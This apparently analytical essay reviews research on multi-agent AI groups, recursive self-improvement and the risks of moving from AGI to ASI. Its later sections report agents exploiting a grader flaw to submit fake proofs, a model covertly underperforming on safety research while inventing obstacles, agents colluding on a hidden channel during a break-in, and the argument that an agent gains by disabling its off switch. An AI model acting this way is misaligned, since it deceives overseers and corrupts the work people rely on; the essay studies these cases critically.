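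Yubin Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison in December 2025 by giving single agents and small teams similar token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step affected the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems.

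Larger groups also give mixed results. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

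Part of this threefold gain seems to come from the group's freedom to search anywhere, since roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group also found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The experiment is better evidence for letting agents choose where to look than for having them work together.

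Agents building one program together depend on one another, while agents hunting for flaws barely do. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared program. The share fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

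The largest run was much more successful. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026 and had an answer 88 hours later. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. People still debate how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point. Without a matching run of, say, 100 agents, nobody can tell how much the other 9,900 contributed.

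Naam reads the experimental data as showing that extra agents mostly add speed. He argues that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, and that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains than experiments have found. He accepts that there is little data so far and that better ways of dividing problems could change this. His argument also concerns copies of today's models. The progress from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 in the game experiment suggests that agents can become better at working together, even if each added agent helps less than the last.

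### Why there is no scaling law for groups

A scaling law for groups would predict a group's performance from its size, as the law for language models predicts loss from parameters and data. In a simple version, the share of problems that a group fails to solve might be

F = E + A/n^a

where n is the number of agents, E is the share that no number of agents could solve, and A and a are constants fitted to experiments. With the invented values E = 0.2, A = 0.4 and a = 0.5, one agent fails on 60% of the problems, 100 agents fail on 24%, and 10,000 agents fail on 20.4%. The first hundredfold increase solves another 36% of the problems and the next solves under 4%.

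Genewein and colleagues also consider a more optimistic possibility, in which a group's abilities grow in proportion to its size or faster. They use the phrase "Multi-Agent Scaling Laws" but don't give a formula. Chen Qian and colleagues published a law of this kind in 2025, after connecting more than 1,000 agents in networks. Performance rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off.

One such curve is not enough to establish a general law. The number of agents is a poor measure of a group's size, since one agent may write a hundred tokens and another a million. The results also depend on the task, the way the group is organized and the underlying model. Kim and colleagues' equation included many of these factors but explained only about half of the variation between their tests. Their teams were also far too small to support a forecast for a million agents. Kozobarich's *What To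 Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a longer-running group that has grown from 4 agents to 27. Its agents now run for eight hours a day instead of two, and their goals change every few weeks, so the effect of the extra agents cannot be isolated from its output.

### Can copies of one model specialize?

Human groups gain from working in parallel and from combining different skills. Genewein and colleagues think today's AI groups gain mostly from parallel work, because the agents' specialization is often superficial. A surgeon and an engineer each spent years learning what the other does not know, whereas two copies of a model have the same training, and telling one to act as a surgeon gives it no new medical knowledge.

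Copies also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the program the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

This similarity makes voting among many copies less useful. If 101 agents are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. On a hard question that each agent gets right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with independent errors lowers accuracy to about 2%.

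Copies can still become different through what they read and do. Some of the 45 agents in the search for security flaws built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Developers could go further by training one copy in a specialty and then running thousands of copies of it. The group's structure could then depend on the expertise it needs, as a hospital's does.

But dividing up knowledge is useful only if the group can combine it again. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For now, splitting a problem among copies makes most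 sense when it is too large for one agent, or when the time saved is worth the extra mistakes.

### The cheaters and whistleblowers experiment

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much a group's rules can matter. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published it on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers set out to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, not whether they would cheat.

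The experiment used 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. Some were easy exercises, and others were open questions. The agents had the same parameters and core instructions, but each had its own mathematical persona. They could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions said that any attempt to bypass the checks would bring "zero credit". The first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently.

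The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems without cheating. Then one agent, prover-theta, got stuck and found a flaw in the grader. An agent could make a statement trivially true by changing its meaning without changing the text that the grader checked. The grader accepted the fake proofs, and the system added them to the library, where other agents found and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

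Nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw freely. Five others refused at first and then joined in. One of these had feared the penalty, but after seeing cheaters receive full credit, it concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Another cheated faster as fewer unclaimed problems remained.

Twenty-four agents resisted without being asked. An agent called prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened and warned three others. Another, prover-rho, confirmed in a private test that the trick worked, declined to use it, reported it and quit. Others boycotted the task or called for the organizers to strip the cheaters of credit. They sent complaints through a feedback channel that no one was reading during the run. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

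Among the agents that noticed, whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters 24 to 14 but could not stop them. According to tbreak, agents could not remove a fake proof from the library or penalize the agent that submitted it. Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They compare the library to a shared pasture or fishery and draw on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage such resources. Successful communities often have penalties that increase with repeated offences, ways to settle disputes, and rules that members help to write.

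Better grading would also have helped. Several agents suggested checking that each proof still matched the original statement, which would have blocked this trick. Paglieri and colleagues reply that fixing flaws one by one becomes a race in which cheaters have the advantage. Their case is stronger outside mathematics, where no program can reliably tell good work from bad. But they did not test whether agents with Ostrom-style rules would have cheated less, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such rules are needed than that they would work.

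Closing the shared channels would have had a drawback too, because the library that spread the trick also let honest agents discover the fraud. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden channel. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) similarly argue that well-behaved individual models are not enough, because safety will depend on the world the agents share.

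The split also suggests that copies are not interchangeable. Agents with identical parameters became cheaters, converts and whistleblowers, and the same division appeared in independent runs. Small differences in persona and experience were apparently enough to produce opposite behaviour.

### AGI as a society

Bratton and colleagues place the social step earlier than Genewein does, because they think AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, they point out that the major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social.

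Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary combination of models, memories and tools. They expect a network's intelligence to lie in its rules, procedures and feedback, and say that well-organized systems can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped when software preserved its reasoning, which supports the point about organization. It supports the claim about societies of agents less strongly, because the improvement came from better memory and didn't require a second agent.

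Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had developed the argument in March with the sociologist James Evans, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, which conflicts with the Legg-Hutter scale behind Genewein's definitions. The societies they describe also include people, with one person directing many agents or many people and agents working together. A mixed group that outperformed everyone else would be hard to place on Genewein's scale, which compares AI systems with groups of humans.

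The most direct evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from single models. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate among several perspectives while solving a problem, and that accuracy improved when researchers encouraged this conversational style. This supports the idea that good reasoning resembles a discussion, but it also weakens the case for using many agents. If one model can conduct the debate by itself, a group has to offer something more, such as different information or enough capacity for a larger job.

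Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical about where such societies could lead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". This directly challenges the idea of fully automated corporations that Genewein and colleagues imagine. It is less of a challenge to Evans and colleagues, who expect people to remain part of the institutions that agents join.

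If Bratton and colleagues are right, a network could pass the AGI threshold even if no single model in it did. Laboratories that tested only one model at a time would then miss it.

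## Fourth path: AI that improves AI

On the first three paths, progress depends on people who design models, gather data and organize agents. The fourth path, which Genewein calls recursive self-improvement (RSI), starts when AI does some of that work. Better AI speeds up research, and the research produces AI that speeds it up further. Genewein and colleagues point out that the research could make these AI systems faster, more capable, or cheap enough to run in greater numbers. They expect the largest effect if AI can do all the research, but the loop can begin long before then.

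### Three forms of self-improvement

In the report, AI can improve AI through better designs and code, better data, or a better division of labour.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to improve code. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of the programs it made faster, by 23%, was part of the software for training Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The feedback loop was real but very weak, since a 1% saving hardly helps anyone build the next model sooner.

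AlphaZero shows how a system can generate data that is better than its own first guesses. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses these numbers to run about 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to bring its first choices closer to the moves found by the search and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next search starts from a stronger network and finds even better moves.

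The network plays much better with the search than without it. In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, the finished network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should win about ten games for every one it loses. Yet even in this loop, improvement levelled off. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and gained little in the remaining five, although it could play as many new games as it needed and the rules always determined the winner.

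Language models that reason at length allow a similar loop, because developers can train the next model on answers that took the last one a long time to find. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly happening already. AI can also help build the training exercises. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that sells laboratories simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. To simulate the purchase of a foreign company with borrowed money, for example, an expert designs documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success. AI agents could speed this up, for instance by interviewing the expert. But people remain part of the loop, because the expert still decides what counts as a good result.

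A better division of labour can help even if no single model improves. Suppose a research project takes 1,000 steps, and a large model does each one for $1. If it learns to pass 900 of them to a small model that costs 10 cents a step, the project costs $190 instead of $1,000, and the laboratory can run five projects for the price of one. One of those projects might produce a better large model, which might in turn divide the work better. Newer models already coordinate better in some experiments, such as one in which Anthropic tried to have groups of agents write a game.

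### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the loop:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

A is AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it increases, and k sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^ε. If ε is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is below 0, the rate falls as AI improves, because the difficulty of finding further gains grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If ε is above 0, the rate keeps rising. The table starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

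| Years | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

For ε = 0.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is the time in years. As t approaches two years, the denominator approaches zero and A grows without limit, which mathematicians call a singularity. The first doubling takes seven months, the second five, and the third three and a half. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. With ε = 0 every doubling takes just over eight months, and with ε = −0.5 the first takes ten months and the second fourteen.

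No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before the two years are over. When A reaches 10,000, the next doubling would take about two days. A large training run takes weeks or months, so progress could not be that fast unless AI found a way to improve models without retraining them. A fixed stock of chips also limits progress, because even the best algorithm needs some computation. Genewein and colleagues say that in finite systems, such frictions typically slow growth far short of the singularity and produce an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth would slow in AI research, where automation has only just begun.

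In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Their curve matched the past well, but annual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. On the predicted date, a little over eight billion people were alive.

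It also matters what A measures. If A is effective compute, and each equal gain in practical ability takes ten times as much of it, then the increase from 1 to 10,000 produces only four such gains. Explosive growth in A could therefore look much less dramatic to someone using the models.

### Why research gets harder

ε falls mainly because research gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry kept up Moore's law only by hiring more and more people.

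The same history also suggests how a self-improvement loop could overcome this difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought roughly five doublings of transistors. If better chips had somehow provided more researchers, as in Solomonoff's 1985 model, research effort would have grown much faster and progress would have accelerated.

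Davidson uses the same ratio for AI:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

He considers a laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays roughly constant. More efficient algorithms let it run more AI researchers on those chips. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the number of researchers, and so on. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency is smaller than the last and progress slows down.

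Plausible estimates of r are so close to the threshold that a modest disagreement about how fast research inputs grow can turn a predicted explosion into a slowdown. If algorithms improve 3x a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, and inputs grow 2.5x a year, r is ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2. If inputs grow 4x a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has, r is 0.8.

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a laboratory cannot copy a data centre the way it can copy a trained model in minutes. Economists often represent this by multiplying labour and compute, for instance by setting research effort equal to the square root of their product. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The loop is stronger if AI researchers also get better, because a good researcher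 learns more from each experiment. But some experiments would still take a long time, because a flaw in a training method may only show up weeks into a run.

Estimates of r may also be too high, because they include algorithmic gains that appear only in larger training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

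In Davidson's example of a company that triples its training run, holding compute constant cuts the yearly gain from 3.3x to 2.5x, which lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real correction to be smaller and doubts that it would do much to prevent an intelligence explosion. That seems right if r is well above 1. But if r is 1.2, cutting it by a quarter brings it to 0.9. He asks companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would largely settle the question.

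### Evidence from Google and Anthropic

A month before Genewein's essay appeared, his employer, Google, concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was taking over some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the process from end to end.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came to a different conclusion about Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks.

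According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval for the ratio: 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period was already fast, since it began around the time progress on Epoch AI's own index nearly doubled in speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

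According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's older models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

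*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Unreleased internal models make this reading hard to sustain. Even well-informed observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

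Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify that finding.

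Anthropic also had money at stake. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the company was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes METR's work as commissioned by Anthropic and METR as close to the industry. METR says it took no payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company during this period.

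Anthropic's public statements had been more modest than METR's estimate, which counts against the idea that the company simply exaggerated. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

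The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. The company therefore had a reason to stay below it, as well as a reason to impress investors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

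### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra puts the required speed-up at 2.5x to 3x, then widens the range to 2x to 3x because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

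Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula, doubling the pace of research with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that it might need to be around 10x after several months. At 10x, every researcher would do ten days' work each day, which is much more than a laboratory would get by hiring ten times as many people, since new employees have to coordinate.

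The result depends heavily on the assumed shares of labour and compute in research effort. If labour counts for 70% and compute for 30%, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5 times takes 3.7 times the labour. With the shares reversed, it takes 21 times the labour.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12x speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. But such surveys are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticized its staff survey for having a small sample and coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the benefit. The amount of code produced is also an unreliable measure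 of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Google and METR studied different companies and may have meant different things by acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic had been as low as 1.3x. Google might not consider a speed-up of that size in its own work significant, especially if it looked at its whole research process instead of scores on well-specified tasks.

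METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers saw "signs of life" that it soon might. That fits Google's account, in which people are still involved. It doesn't rule out a doubled pace, because AI can speed up a laboratory without having any important ideas. Suppose a team thinks of 20 promising ideas a month but has time to try only five. If AI writes the code and the team can try ten, progress might double even though people supplied every idea. The gain would stop when the team had tried all 20, or when it ran out of chips.

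Faster research today also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research despite limited compute, and that research has to produce more capable AI.

Davidson changed his view of the first link most after METR's result, because a moderate gain in ability brought a large gain in labour. The result also counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, under which extra labour would have achieved almost nothing while compute grew at its old pace. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. He changed his view of the third link only slightly. He now thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable. He also expects that full automation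 would make progress two to three times faster, even if the loop did not speed up further after that.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) took a similar position in March, before METR's result. Lambert expected AI coding tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress and thought self-improvement was real, but argued that it would not lead to a sudden takeoff. A doubled pace at one company is compatible with that view, but another doubling on the same stock of chips would be much harder to reconcile with it.

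### Judging superhuman work

A self-improvement loop can only improve what can be measured. In chess, the rules determine who won, so AlphaZero had a perfect measure of success. Evaluation is much less reliable in most research, and Genewein and colleagues include the difficulty of evaluating systems that surpass their evaluators among their seven bottlenecks.

*재귀적 자기 개선(RSI, Recursive Self-Improvement) 기법에 대한 서베이 연구 (2/2)* (2026), a Korean summary of a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks four kinds of judge from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, the results of running a program, models trained to act as judges, and signals from within the improving model, such as its confidence. The survey found that self-improvement had worked best with the most reliable judges, though this is a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Theoretical papers suggest that a loop with no outside evidence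 gets worse over time.

Such a loop can fail if the model rewards its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, or if its outputs become more and more alike. The model may also get stuck in one way of framing a problem, which, according to the survey, the score the loop tracks cannot reveal. A flawed judge can do as much damage as no judge. In Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, the grader accepted 34 fake proofs in 27 minutes. Training the next model on those proofs as examples of success would have taught it to cheat.

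Research by AI already has this problem. In one test covered by the survey, AI agents doing scientific work violated standards of research integrity in 34.2% of cases across seven models. Scientists therefore have to check every result. If AI produces 1,000 results a day and each takes an expert two hours to verify, a laboratory needs 250 full-time experts to keep up.

AI could do the checking, though the survey ranks trained judges below proof checkers and the results of running a program. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which test every attempt automatically, have improved the infrastructure that AI runs on. But for agents that do broader scientific work, checking has not kept up with output. A judge built from the same model as the research agent may also share its mistakes and therefore approve them.

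Human experts are an uncertain standard too. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so a test based on expert opinion cannot show that a model has surpassed the experts. Measuring progress is also getting harder more generally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this for the abilities that matter most to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR noted that models were increasingly getting near-perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

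A laboratory that judges ideas poorly wastes compute testing bad ones. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and a judge is right about each one 60% of the time. The judge keeps six good ideas and 396 bad ones, so the laboratory runs about 67 experiments for each success. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, it runs about 26, and with no judge it runs 100. Weak evaluation therefore worsens the bottleneck that AI researchers were supposed to relieve.

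This works only where an experiment gives a quick, clear result. Researchers can tell in days or weeks whether a new training method is faster. It can take much longer to find out whether a model will behave well after a year of unsupervised work, or whether a new theory of learning is worth building on, and more AI researchers would not shorten the wait by much.

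## The risks of the transition

The page for Genewein's essay describes it as exploring "risks on the transition from AGI to ASI", but none of the essay's eight section headings mentions risk. According to press accounts, he warns that groups of agents could spread false information, manipulate one another or collude, that people may be unable to judge superhuman work, and that rapid change could strain society. Researchers can already study most of these problems with today's agents.

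For example, one agent can mislead a whole group by never changing its estimate. Suppose nine agents agree on an estimate and a tenth has a different one. After every exchange, the nine move halfway towards the average of all ten, while the tenth stays where it is. After 14 exchanges the nine are about halfway to the tenth agent's estimate, and they eventually adopt it even if it is wrong.

The June report discusses risk more in its closing sections, where Genewein and colleagues consider what goals an ASI might pursue. They expect developers to give agents more autonomy because human feedback is slow and expensive. They ask whether superhuman systems will be easier or harder to align with the goals people intend, and how scientists could reach a consensus if AI produced an overwhelming volume of results. But they work on the assumption that researchers will have solved safety and alignment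 "to a sufficient degree", which they admit is "by no means a given".

### DeepMind's four classes of risk

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper that sorts risks by their cause (Google, 2025).

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Treatment in the June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes | A criminal has a model attack a hospital's computers | Mainly as a possible reason to slow AI down |
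| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly does something its developer would not want | A model deceives the people overseeing it | Short discussion of goals, but assumes a solution |
| Mistakes | An AI system does harm without realizing it | An agent overloads a power line that it doesn't know needs repair | Mainly as accidents that could lead to a slowdown |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations and AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Companies automate decisions until nobody can step in | Agent groups, economic change and competition between states |

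Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice to deal with most mistakes, and they largely leave structural risks to others because no single developer can fix them. Most of the risks Genewein reportedly names are structural, so his essay and their safety paper focus on different risks.

But neither offers a plan for controlling an ASI. The safety paper covers systems up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and its authors hope to adapt their methods as AI improves, partly with AI's help. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*, Google DeepMind expects current methods, particularly neural networks, to remain the main path to AGI. Some of the company's defences depend on that expectation being right. For example, in their essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Anca Dragan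 recommend monitoring a model's written reasoning for scheming and deception, but a new kind of system from Genewein's second path might not reason in words.

The paper's reception was mixed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it an "admirable effort" in Fortune (2025) but asked for much more. Legg told Axios (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025) that no single step would make AGI safe and that the technology "can and should be regulated".

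### Gaps that the essay's purpose doesn't explain

An essay about how capable AI could become doesn't need to explain how to align it, especially when the same institute publishes safety researchers' work on alignment. The essay's gap on misuse is harder to excuse, because Genewein's own cost projection implies that misuse will get cheaper. If the price of AI work falls fourfold a year, an attack that needs $1 million of compute today will need about $1,000 in five years. Cheaper searches for security flaws in software such as the Linux kernel would help attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws.

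This is already a practical concern. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety framework, in one of its models. This is a weaker claim than having found such capabilities. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismantled the team responsible for these ratings. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the warning is OpenAI's own and the news about the team comes from the *Financial Times*. Defenders can use the same models, but an attacker can still exploit any vulnerable machine they haven't patched.

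The assumption about alignment also leaves out many risks, because even perfectly obedient AI could do great harm. Genewein and colleagues cite *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) for its growth estimates, but it also lists many dangers besides AI takeover, including highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, and values that become permanently fixed. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would depend on fewer people who might refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider which problems could wait for an aligned superintelligence to help solve them. Some arise too early, and for others the opportunity to act may close first.

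The assumption also affects Genewein's forecast. He and his co-authors acknowledge that people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in research, so alignment problems could slow progress.

### Goals that nobody gave the system

In the standard argument about misalignment, a capable agent has a reason to acquire more money, computing power and time, even if power isn't its goal, because they make almost any goal easier to achieve. This is called *instrumental convergence*. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which would prevent the agent from achieving its goal. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a job, and its operators stop it 10% of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 points if it allows this and one point if it disables the off switch.

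One proposed remedy gives an interrupted agent the points it would otherwise have earned. The agent then expects the same score whether or not it is interrupted, so it gains nothing by disabling its off switch. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into other agents. Genewein and colleagues say that self-preservation has "known theoretical solutions", though they add that applying these to frontier systems remains an open challenge. Even with that caveat, the claim is too generous, because Nate Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 paper they cite, concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and described the problem as wide open.

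Genewein and colleagues also discuss *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answers can still affect the world. If it publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has some incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Another idea is an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. Such an agent would have no reason to keep fooling its own sensors and would avoid destroying things it could learn from, but it might still seek a great deal of computing power or run experiments that people would object to.

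Real models have begun to behave in unintended ways that matter for safety. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The behaviour grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

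OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The result is therefore poor evidence of hostile aims, but much better evidence that a model can hide what it is doing from the people who rely on its work. If a laboratory used AI for both safety and capabilities research, a gap like this would mean about three-eighths less safety research for the same effort. On Genewein's fourth path, safety could then fall further behind with every generation of models.

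### The July break-in and METR's October review

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which published an investigation in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

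Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated bugs. Developers give a group of agents a goal, an automatic grader and a lot of compute. When the usual methods fail, the agents look for others and find some that the grader's designers never anticipated. A grader can check only for behaviour that somebody thought of, and this limit also let the cheating spread in Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents.

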